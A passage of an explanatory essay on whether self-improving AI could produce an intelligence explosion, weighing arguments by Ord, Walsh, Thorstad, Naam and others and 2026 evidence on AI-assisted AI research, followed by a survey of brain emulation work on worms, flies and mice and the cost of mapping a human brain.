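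The infinities in the table are a sign that the equation has stopped describing anything real. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord found that they also depend on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and he proved that intelligence cannot become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

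Suppose *k* is 2 but each generation takes a year, so that intelligence rises once a year by 0.1 × *I*². In the continuous equation, intelligence becomes infinite in year 10. In the yearly version it is only about 6 by then, but it reaches about 400 in year 14 and 16,000 in year 15. A fixed generation time therefore rules out the mathematical singularity, but growth this fast would still be hard to control.

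The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how generation times might shrink. If computers double in speed every two years of research, and programs running on those computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, for a total of four years. But new chips need new factories, which take time to build even if the thinking is faster. Ord notes that some improvements take decades, such as a successor to the machines that print today's chips, while others take months, such as a better way to train a model. Changing the software around a model can take seconds, but he expects such changes to soon stop helping if the model itself stays the same.

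He therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over more of the research, settle at a fast exponential rate once generation times stopped shrinking, and finally level off.

### Does faster thinking make a better mind?

The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but not runaway growth. He gave six arguments against runaway growth in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), and Yampolskiy (2017) answered each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

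In his best-known argument, Walsh says that speeding up a dog's brain would probably not enable it to play chess, so speed alone does not bring intelligence. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years. A better reply is that the dog lacks an ability that a human-level machine has by definition. Chalmers imagined a being that could do in one second what took hundreds of brilliant people in the Manhattan Project five years. Such a being might have no new kind of thought, but it would be far more capable than any person or organisation. Walsh's example is therefore good evidence against expecting fast hardware alone to produce human-level machines, but it is a poor guide to what those machines could do if they ran faster.

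Walsh also denied that human intelligence is a special tipping point. He placed it on a range that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and argued that nothing guarantees people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. He was right that the argument for an explosion assumes they are. But the human level matters in practice because people do the work of improving AI, so a machine that matched them at that work could add to the workforce or replace it.

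Walsh thought one of his strongest points was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. By 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved the methods for training them. Yampolskiy considered this objection probably the strongest of the six. He answered that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show how much better the next machine would be. Walsh's example is now dated, because AI systems write code and help run experiments for their own developers.

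His argument from diminishing returns is that a system could improve forever without passing a fixed limit. If it starts at 1 and its successive gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, it never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy replied that gains can shrink without producing a ceiling. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows beyond any limit, but it takes 12,367 terms to reach 10. If each term represented a year's work, that growth would be too slow to count as an explosion. Such small gains would produce runaway growth only if the generations also got much shorter.

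Walsh's last two arguments concern limits. Physical laws restrict any machine, and complex systems may have limits of their own, just as people seem able to maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Some mathematical problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. Others can be solved in principle, but the work grows so quickly with problem size that even exponentially improving machines could handle only small cases.

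These limits also apply to people, and a machine could be vastly more capable than any person without solving an undecidable problem. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence. Energy is not an obvious obstacle to human-level machines, since a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains. Machines need far more power than brains for many tasks, but that inefficiency leaves room for improvement.

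### Are good ideas getting too hard to find?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputed the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines might approach the human level.

He began by arguing that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs excellent evidence. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated human population growth and reached infinity in 2026. The world instead has a little over 8 billion people, and growth has slowed. Defenders can point out that accelerating growth has happened before. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found that population growth sped up over most of the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people.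 That makes acceleration less extraordinary, but the recent slowdown shows that it can stop.

Thorstad's next reason is that researchers find the easiest ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

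The standard reply is that the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Economists often write the growth of knowledge or efficiency, *A*, as:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The larger *β* is, the faster ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, even exponential growth is impossible if *β* is above zero. But if the researchers are AI programs, doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes the earlier one with *k* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.7, growth accelerates when *β* is 0.5 (*k* = 1.2), even though ideas keep getting harder to find, but not when *β*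 is 1 (*k* = 0.7).

Moore's law is an awkward example for Thorstad on this point. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million, and an 18-fold increase in research effort was enough to keep up that pace. If the researchers had been programs whose number rose in proportion to chip power, there would have been about 3 million times as many of them by the end. The comparison leaves out the factories and equipment that chip research also needs, but it shows that ideas can get harder to find without slowing progress.

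Thorstad's third reason, bottlenecks, concerns those omitted needs. If nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In AI research, an obvious candidate for the remaining tenth is running experiments, because testing an idea often means training a model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that sceptics believe computing power and researchers' work are complements, so adding much more of one helps little without the other. A million AI researchers with only enough chips for a hundred experiments would spend most of their time waiting. This is a serious objection to a runaway driven by software alone, though its strength depends on how much better researchers could get at choosing experiments.

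Physical constraints are the fourth reason. Thorstad draws them mainly from the difficulties of shrinking transistors, which threaten cheap hardware more than better algorithms.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold in 50 years, but it would be strange to call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

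Ord points out that whether such gains count as linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in Elo points is exponential in those odds. This weakens Thorstad's argument from performance, but it equally weakens any claim that intelligence is growing exponentially. A measure of the amount of research done by machines would be more useful to both sides.

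Thorstad also found weaknesses in the case for superhuman machines. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that high returns will last. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave an example in which intelligence reaches infinity in 18 months, assuming that each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom based this on the steady doubling of computing power through roughly constant effort, but the effort had actually risen 18-fold.

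These criticisms leave the strongest forecasts with little support but do not disprove them. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper, but changed this to "undersupported" in the journal version (2024).

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author replied in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025) that a weaker form of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Another paper, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI systems enough to affect safety within a short time.

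Readers of Davidson's paper questioned whether doubling the number of AI researchers would double their output. His co-author asked them to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher, instead of hiring more engineers. A company hires from a limited pool, so each new engineer is likely to be less able than the last, while every copy would be as good as Ava. A critic answered that a firm of Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that copies would be most useful for trying many approaches to a well-defined problem and least useful for noticing that everyone had misunderstood it.

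### Could it happen overnight?

Naam argued against a hard take-off, a form of runaway growth in which a machine reaches godlike intelligence within days or minutes. He assumed that the difficulty of designing intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence produced. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19 per cent, and the gains would keep shrinking until intelligence had doubled overall.

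These figures assume that the intelligence of the best machine a designer can build grows with the square root of the designer's own intelligence. If a human team of intelligence 1 builds a machine of intelligence 2, that machine can build one of intelligence 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next has about 3.4, and the sequence approaches 4. Naam's original post, which Gwern quotes, gave a much lower result, with the machine able to design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That version leaves out the multiplier of 2, so it would also imply that the human team could not have built a machine more intelligent than itself.

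Even the corrected calculation assumes that each designer makes one effort of a fixed size and then stops. Suppose instead that effort accumulates, that the total needed grows with the square of the intelligence reached, and that machines supply effort in proportion to their intelligence. Intelligence then grows linearly, without hitting a ceiling or exploding. Growth can be faster if the machines can also make more copies of themselves. Naam's example therefore shows that runaway growth is not inevitable, but the ceiling results from his assumptions.

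Naam's second argument is that corporations are already superhuman intelligences. Intel combines tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors to design better processors, some of which it then uses to design the next ones. This loop helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Naam expected the first machine more intelligent than a person to be far less capable than all the people who had contributed to building it, and he did not expect it to take over the world.

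Intel's history is good evidence that a feedback loop can run for decades without exploding, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because Intel cannot copy its best engineers or make them think ten times faster.

The novelist William Hertling agreed with Naam's conclusion about a hard take-off and added another reason for it. Suppose the first human-level machine needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 possible improvements to test. If each takes 10 hours of training and two hours of testing, and the machine can test only one at a time, a single round takes 1.4 years.

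But Hertling expected a slower kind of singularity. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the machine that needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. The same number of computers as at the start could then run 10,000 copies, or one copy thinking 10,000 times faster. Chess is a precedent, because the best program can run on millions of computers while each human champion is one person. At the rate Epoch AI measured up to 2025, falling hardware prices alone would take about 23 years to produce the same 10,000-fold gain.

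Large numbers of copies could also arrive much sooner than Hertling expected. Today's largest training runs use about 10^27 FLOP. A 100-day run of that size would need computers performing more than 10^20 FLOP/s. If a human-level machine needed only 10^15 FLOP/s to run, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain, those computers could run more than 100,000 copies as soon as training ended. This makes a large artificial workforce more likely and Hertling's assumption of one test at a time less likely. Each copy would still need additional computing power for its experiments.

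### Is there a ladder to climb?

Other critics object to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. In "The Betterness Explosion", a 2011 blog post, Robin Hanson imagined someone who discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve themselves and then the theory itself, and soon becomes powerful enough to rule the world. The story sounds silly because there is no reason to expect one theory to cover better hair, better jokes and better businesses. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" likewise covers many separate mental abilities, which improve through many separate discoveries.

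Chalmers reported a similar parody that a teacher put to him at Berkeley. If we could teach someone to be a "superteacher", that person could teach even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. The argument fails because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and because human brains limit what anyone can learn. Chalmers thought AI might avoid both problems, since designers can change the system itself.

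The success of language models is some evidence against Hanson's view. One method of training improved translation, programming, mathematics and conversation together, as one would expect if many abilities have a common source. But the improvement has been uneven, and developers have needed other methods for particular abilities.

Kevin Kelly's essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, takes the objection further. Kelly argues that squirrels, dolphins, parrots and people can't be ranked on one scale, since a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns and no person could. He sees human intelligence as one specialised combination of abilities among many possible ones, and expects machines to be different from us rather than superior to us. He also expects that a machine designed to do everything would do each thing less well than a specialised one.

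Two machines can be compared without a single scale if one does better on every task, since it is then better however one weighs the tasks. Chalmers also restated his argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. For example, good programmers might write better programs for doing science even if they were poor scientists themselves. Kelly is still right that the strength of these links is uncertain, and runaway progress in programming need not bring equal progress in diplomacy or medicine.

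Kelly calls the belief that progress needs only more intelligence "thinkism". No amount of thought can reveal how cells age without experiments, and experiments on living things take time. This is a strong objection to forecasts that superhuman machines would cure every disease within days. It is much weaker in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof at once, and AI research lies somewhere between biology and mathematics.

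Hanson also objected that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to be interesting. IQ scores have risen by about three points per decade and culture keeps developing, so he thought intelligence would eventually reach extraordinary levels anyway. Chalmers answered that three points per decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

### AI research by AI in 2026

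Developers now have direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

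People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. If each of those changes took as much human time as before and the other 12 per cent took none, the same staff could complete only about 14 per cent more changes. The real increase may be much larger, because steering an AI usually takes less time than writing the code. But code is only one part of the research, and a lab may complete far more changes without discovering better methods any sooner.

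A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). His remark and the October report can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate, as the chip industry needed 18 times the research effort to sustain Moore's law. Progress may also have sped up after the period the report covered. The October findings deserve more weight because they rest on an index measured over time.

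*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, provides stronger evidence of research ability. It gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, which separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

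This result bears on the argument about scarce computing power, because better choices let a lab learn more from the same chips. At 2.3 times the efficiency, Hertling's 1.4-year round of tests would take about seven months. But eight tasks cannot represent a whole research programme, in which someone also has to decide which problems are worth years of work. Models did worse than people in the separate test of judging proposals for AI safety research.

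In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. A hospital, for example, has to train staff, check safety and settle who is responsible for mistakes before it can let AI make decisions.

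Institutions slow AI's effects on the wider world more than they slow its development. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. Capabilities could therefore rise quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy changed slowly. So the three researchers' call for institutional reform and a more resilient society makes sense even to someone who expects faster progress than they do.

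### Some fields, every field, or runaway growth

Machines have clearly surpassed people in some fields, so this part of premise 5 no longer depends on forecasts. Chess was an early example, and AI has now proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. TasteVal shows that machines have also surpassed people in part of AI research.

No machine has yet surpassed people in every field. DeepMind's engineers still steer most code changes, which they would not need to do if its models were better at every part of the job, and models still judge some research less well than experts. Measures of overall progress can hide such gaps. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and that length could in theory become infinite. Ord points out that this would show only that agents were perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test. The agents might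 still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to learn continually from experience. The evidence gives good reason to expect machines to gain more superhuman abilities, but it does not show when, or whether, a single machine will have all of them.

Evidence for runaway growth is weaker still. AI already helps to build AI, so the loop that Good described has begun, but the most direct measurement of a leading lab's progress showed a steady rate. Researchers' opinions do not settle the matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked researchers about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer gave this argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, the same as in two earlier surveys.

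A steady rate in 2026 does not rule out a later acceleration, because people still do an important part of the work and their speed limits the whole process. Removing the last human bottleneck could matter more than removing the earlier ones. Rising growth rates would be a warning, but they would not prove that growth was heading towards infinity. Growth could be 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the next, and continue in this way without ever reaching a mathematical singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading labs to report how long each generation of AI takes to produce, since a steep fall in that time would be one of the clearest signs that the loop was speeding up.

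## Can a brain be scanned and run on a computer?

Premise 4 of the argument from computing power allows three routes from fast hardware to a human-level machine, the most literal of which is to scan a brain and run a copy of it. As with the simulated MOS 6502 chip, this wouldn't require explaining how the original works as a whole, but it would require knowing how each neuron behaves, which nobody yet does. Researchers have mapped all the neurons in a fruit fly's brain and used the map to predict some of the fly's reactions correctly. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons, mainly for lack of data about living brains rather than computing power.

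### From living tissue to a running model

To emulate a brain, researchers first record as many neurons as they can in the living animal, both to learn how the cells behave and to collect data for testing the finished model. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, using proteins that glow when a neuron fires, but usually too slowly to pick out single spikes. Electrodes detect spikes to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand cells. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at the same time.

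The remaining steps destroy the brain and rebuild it as a program:

1. Preserve the tissue with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope.
3. Trace the wiring. Software follows each fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Infer how each cell behaves, including how strongly it affects others and what makes it fire.
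5. Run the model, calculating each neuron's voltage from moment to moment and passing on its spikes.
6. Give the model a simulated or robotic body, so that it receives sensations and its output causes movement.
7. Compare it with the living animal, using recordings and behaviour that played no part in building it.

Step 4 is the hardest to do from images. An electron microscope shows where neurons touch but reveals little about the molecules that determine what happens there. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it preserves labels attached to particular proteins.

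Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing what happens inside. An emulation must also reproduce the internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could simulate the writer well, but it would probably invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

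A model can have the right kind of internal causes and still be inaccurate, so even an emulation needs the comparison in step 7. Zanichelli and colleagues also reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The physicist Richard Jones accepts that someone will probably map all the connections in a human brain within decades. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he argues that such a map would still be far from enough to simulate the brain. The equations for a synapse contain numbers that differ between synapses and change as signals pass through. Without knowing what the molecules in each synapse are doing, a modeller would have to measure these numbers at every synapse of a living brain, which nobody can do.

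Jones thinks simulating a brain would take more than filling in the missing numbers because the brain, unlike a chip, has no clean separation between logic and physics, and its activity constantly rebuilds its own parts. He regards the molecule, not the neuron or the synapse, as the basic unit of information processing in living things. A protein can act as a logic gate by changing shape when a particular chemical binds to it, and even an amoeba uses networks of such proteins to find food. The channels and receptors in neurons also work by changing shape. Jones concludes that a true simulation of a brain would have to follow its molecules, and that no foreseeable computer could do this.

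The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller made a related argument in the New York Times in 2015. Myers, the biologist who disputed Kurzweil's use of the genome, quotes it in Freethought Blogs' *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*. A wiring map might give each synapse's average strength, but Miller pointed out that the actual strength changes with every signal, over periods from thousandths of a second to tens of seconds, and more permanently as the animal learns. He compared using a fixed strength to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

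Each synapse also contains over 1,000 different proteins. Miller suggested that some of these proteins control how easily the synapse changes. The brain needs some synapses to change easily so that it can form new memories, and others to resist change so that new memories don't soon overwrite old ones.

Jones and Miller are right that a list of connections is not enough, but that doesn't mean a computer has to track every molecule. If thousands of proteins together set a synapse's strength and the rule by which it changes, a program could store the strength and the rule and ignore the proteins. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, a reply to Miller, argues that the brain is too noisy to depend on details as fine as single molecules. Microscope images can show a synapse's approximate strength, but nobody yet knows how to infer the rule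 from them.

Commenters on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay about models of the fly brain, discussed how much error a copy of a brain could tolerate. One noted that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off weights. Another replied that such errors are mostly independent of one another, whereas leaving out a whole signalling pathway distorts the entire brain in the same way. A tiny dose of LSD causes such a distortion, with dramatic effects. This is a good reason to worry more about an unknown mechanism than about small measurement errors.

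Jones also objected that a dead brain has lost its electrical activity. This loss seems to matter less for long-term memories. *Structural brain preservation* describes an operation in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. Patients keep their long-term memories and personalities, so these must depend on structures that persist when the activity stops. Whatever a person was thinking at the time would probably be lost.

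Jones suggested, very tentatively, that random events of quantum origin might make uploading impossible in principle. But an emulation would only have to make such events as likely as they were in the original brain, not repeat each one.

The psychologist Gary Marcus criticised Miller for considering the brain's complexity but not the pace of technological progress, and thought uploads would very probably arrive within a century or two. Miller had seen no reason in principle why they could not be made in the very far future. Myers replied to Marcus that an upload must also get the details right, because a copy as complicated as someone's brain but with different connections would be a copy of somebody else. This makes uploading a particular person harder than emulating a typical human brain, but a human-level machine requires only the typical brain.

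### Why 302 neurons were not enough

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and any laptop could run a model of them. In 1986 the biologist John White and his colleagues produced a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons, pieced together from five worms. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts more than 25 years of attempts to turn this map into a working simulation.

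A team at Hiroshima University published a virtual worm in 2004 that reacted to pokes on the head. The researchers did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction, but many other sets of values might have worked equally well. The OpenWorm project aimed at a complete and realistic model but stalled for lack of data. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on a separate attempt at MIT, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem of simulating the worm were still open in 2020. He abandoned his project the next year, and the problem was still open in 2025.

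For most of that time, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties accurately only by attaching an electrode to it by hand, and they could manage about three neurons at once. Newer microscopes can record activity throughout the worm's nervous system, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover only about half of its neurons. The same neuron also varies from worm to worm, so researchers need data from thousands of worms, according to the Asterisk essay.

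Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models reproduce some behaviours of the worm C. elegans in a simulated body and surroundings. None reproduces the full range of a real worm's behaviour. This is the clearest evidence that hardware does not determine when the first emulation will arrive, since computers already had more than enough power decades ago to simulate the worm's 302 neurons.

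### A model of the whole fly brain

Fruit fly brains have given better results than worm brains, although they have far more neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version of the map to model 127,400 neurons, about 91 per cent of the total.

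Their model describes each neuron with two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, *g* is its current input, and time is in milliseconds. Without input, *v* drifts back to −52. If *v* reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike at an excitatory synapse adds 0.275 to *g*, and each spike at an inhibitory synapse subtracts the same amount. With these values, a resting neuron fires if spikes arrive at about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

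The map supplied only the wiring and the number of synapses. Another program had predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits others. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same electrical properties, taken from earlier studies of flies, and adjusted only the figure of 0.275. They also assumed that neurons stay silent until stimulated, and left out hunger, neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as signals) and direct electrical connections between cells.

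The researchers first switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths.

The researchers tested the model against live flies by activating 106 types of neuron, one at a time, in both. In the flies, they used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The model predicted that 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of these did make flies extend the proboscis. Activating 4 of the other 95 types also made flies extend it. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, although guessing "no" every time would have been right about 92.

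A more impressive result involved taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to mildly salty food. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. When Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons in live flies, the flies responded less to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one. Of the 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91 per cent were right. Excluding the 106 types in the optogenetic test, 84 per cent were right.

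Some of the errors have clear causes. A real neuron can trigger a response by silencing another neuron that was holding the response back, but the model cannot reproduce this because all its neurons start out silent. The model also failed on a neuron that seems to signal with neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues noted a similar problem in *C. elegans*, where wiring alone is a poor predictor of how activity spreads because neurons also send chemical signals outside their synapses.

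The predictions covered only feeding and antenna grooming, but they show that wiring can explain a surprising amount of a fly's behaviour. Wiring may explain less of human behaviour. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that the wiring is very similar from one fly to another, while learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Researchers can therefore use data from other flies to fill gaps in a model of one fly, but they could not recover a person's memories this way.

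### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The engineers combined the brain model of Shiu, who now works at Eon, with an existing model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program feeds sensory signals from the body into the brain model, calculates the model's response and uses it to steer the body.

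Eon's engineers designed most of the connection between brain and body themselves. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a few of them. The engineers set by hand how strongly these neurons affect speed and turning. Controllers that had learned to imitate real flies then moved the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, do this work, but Eon's program simulates none of them. The activity of the visual system, prominent in the video, had little effect on what the simulated fly did, and Eon called it somewhat "decorative".

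*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a simple script with only three rules could have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The essay describes joining the two models as useful engineering, but the fly's lifelike movements are not evidence that its brain model is accurate.

A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington soon demonstrated the problem. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how the team connected a simulated fly's body to a network based on the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, then trained a small network to translate the worm network's output into a fly's gait. Antipov reports that the simulated fly walked realistically on six legs. This is biologically absurd, because a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has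 neurons altogether, but it shows that with enough training, a network based on the wrong brain can appear to control a body.

The same caution applies when a model uses the brain of the animal it simulates. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial network with the same connections as a fly's brain and trained it to move a simulated fly. The connections came from a real animal, but training determined how the network used them.

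A better map appeared on 3 September 2026, when researchers at Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the connectome of a male fly. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. It covers the ventral nerve cord as well as the brain, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026). Modellers can therefore try to simulate the neurons that Eon replaced with trained controllers, although the map still does not include the muscles.

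Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, one programmer fed each frame of Doom into the model's sensory neurons and turned the resulting activity into movements. Whenever the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells to discourage the mistake. Another programmer used the model to steer Mario, but it ran him straight into walls.

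Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the fly's wiring. The creator of one that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it worked only on the track used to train it, and it made little use of what was on the screen. Other programmers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or used training to adjust the connectome model itself. Success at the game in these cases shows that the training worked but does not show that a fly's brain could play.

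### A mouse cortex without a wiring map

Eon planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped all their connections. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons and makes up 0.2 per cent of the brain's volume.

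Researchers have simulated a mouse's whole cortex without such a map. In November 2025 the Allen Institute announced that it and colleagues in Japan had modelled almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on the supercomputer Fugaku. They divided each neuron into many compartments and calculated the electrical currents in each, so the model includes dendrites, which the fly model lacks. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that the computer took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

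The properties of the neurons and the general pattern of connections came from the institute's databases of real mice. Nobody has traced the 26 billion individual synapses, so software generated connections that fit the general pattern. The simulation showed the cortex at rest and without the other parts of the brain, so there is no behaviour to compare with a living mouse's. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, called the simulation a technical milestone. It shows that a computer can run a model of this size and detail, but not that the model works like a mouse's cortex.

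Computing power would still be a serious obstacle to running a human brain at this level of detail. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons as the simulation. If the computation needed grew in proportion to the number of neurons, Fugaku would run the brain about 275,000 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would take 18 doublings of computing power, or about 31 years at Epoch AI's rate of 1.7 years per doubling.

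Computers can already run simplified neurons in much larger numbers. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator on the LineShine supercomputer that works at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, Moravec's estimate for the human brain. But no one has a map of a human brain to run on it.

### What would a human map cost?

Tracing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original map of *C. elegans*, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of their findings, projects about $1 by 2030. For the 86 billion neurons in a human brain, these prices give:

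86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion

86 billion × $1 = $86 billion

The higher figure is more than a quarter of the annual output of the United States, but a large government programme could pay for the lower one. A mouse's brain would cost $7 billion at $100 per neuron and $70 million at $1.

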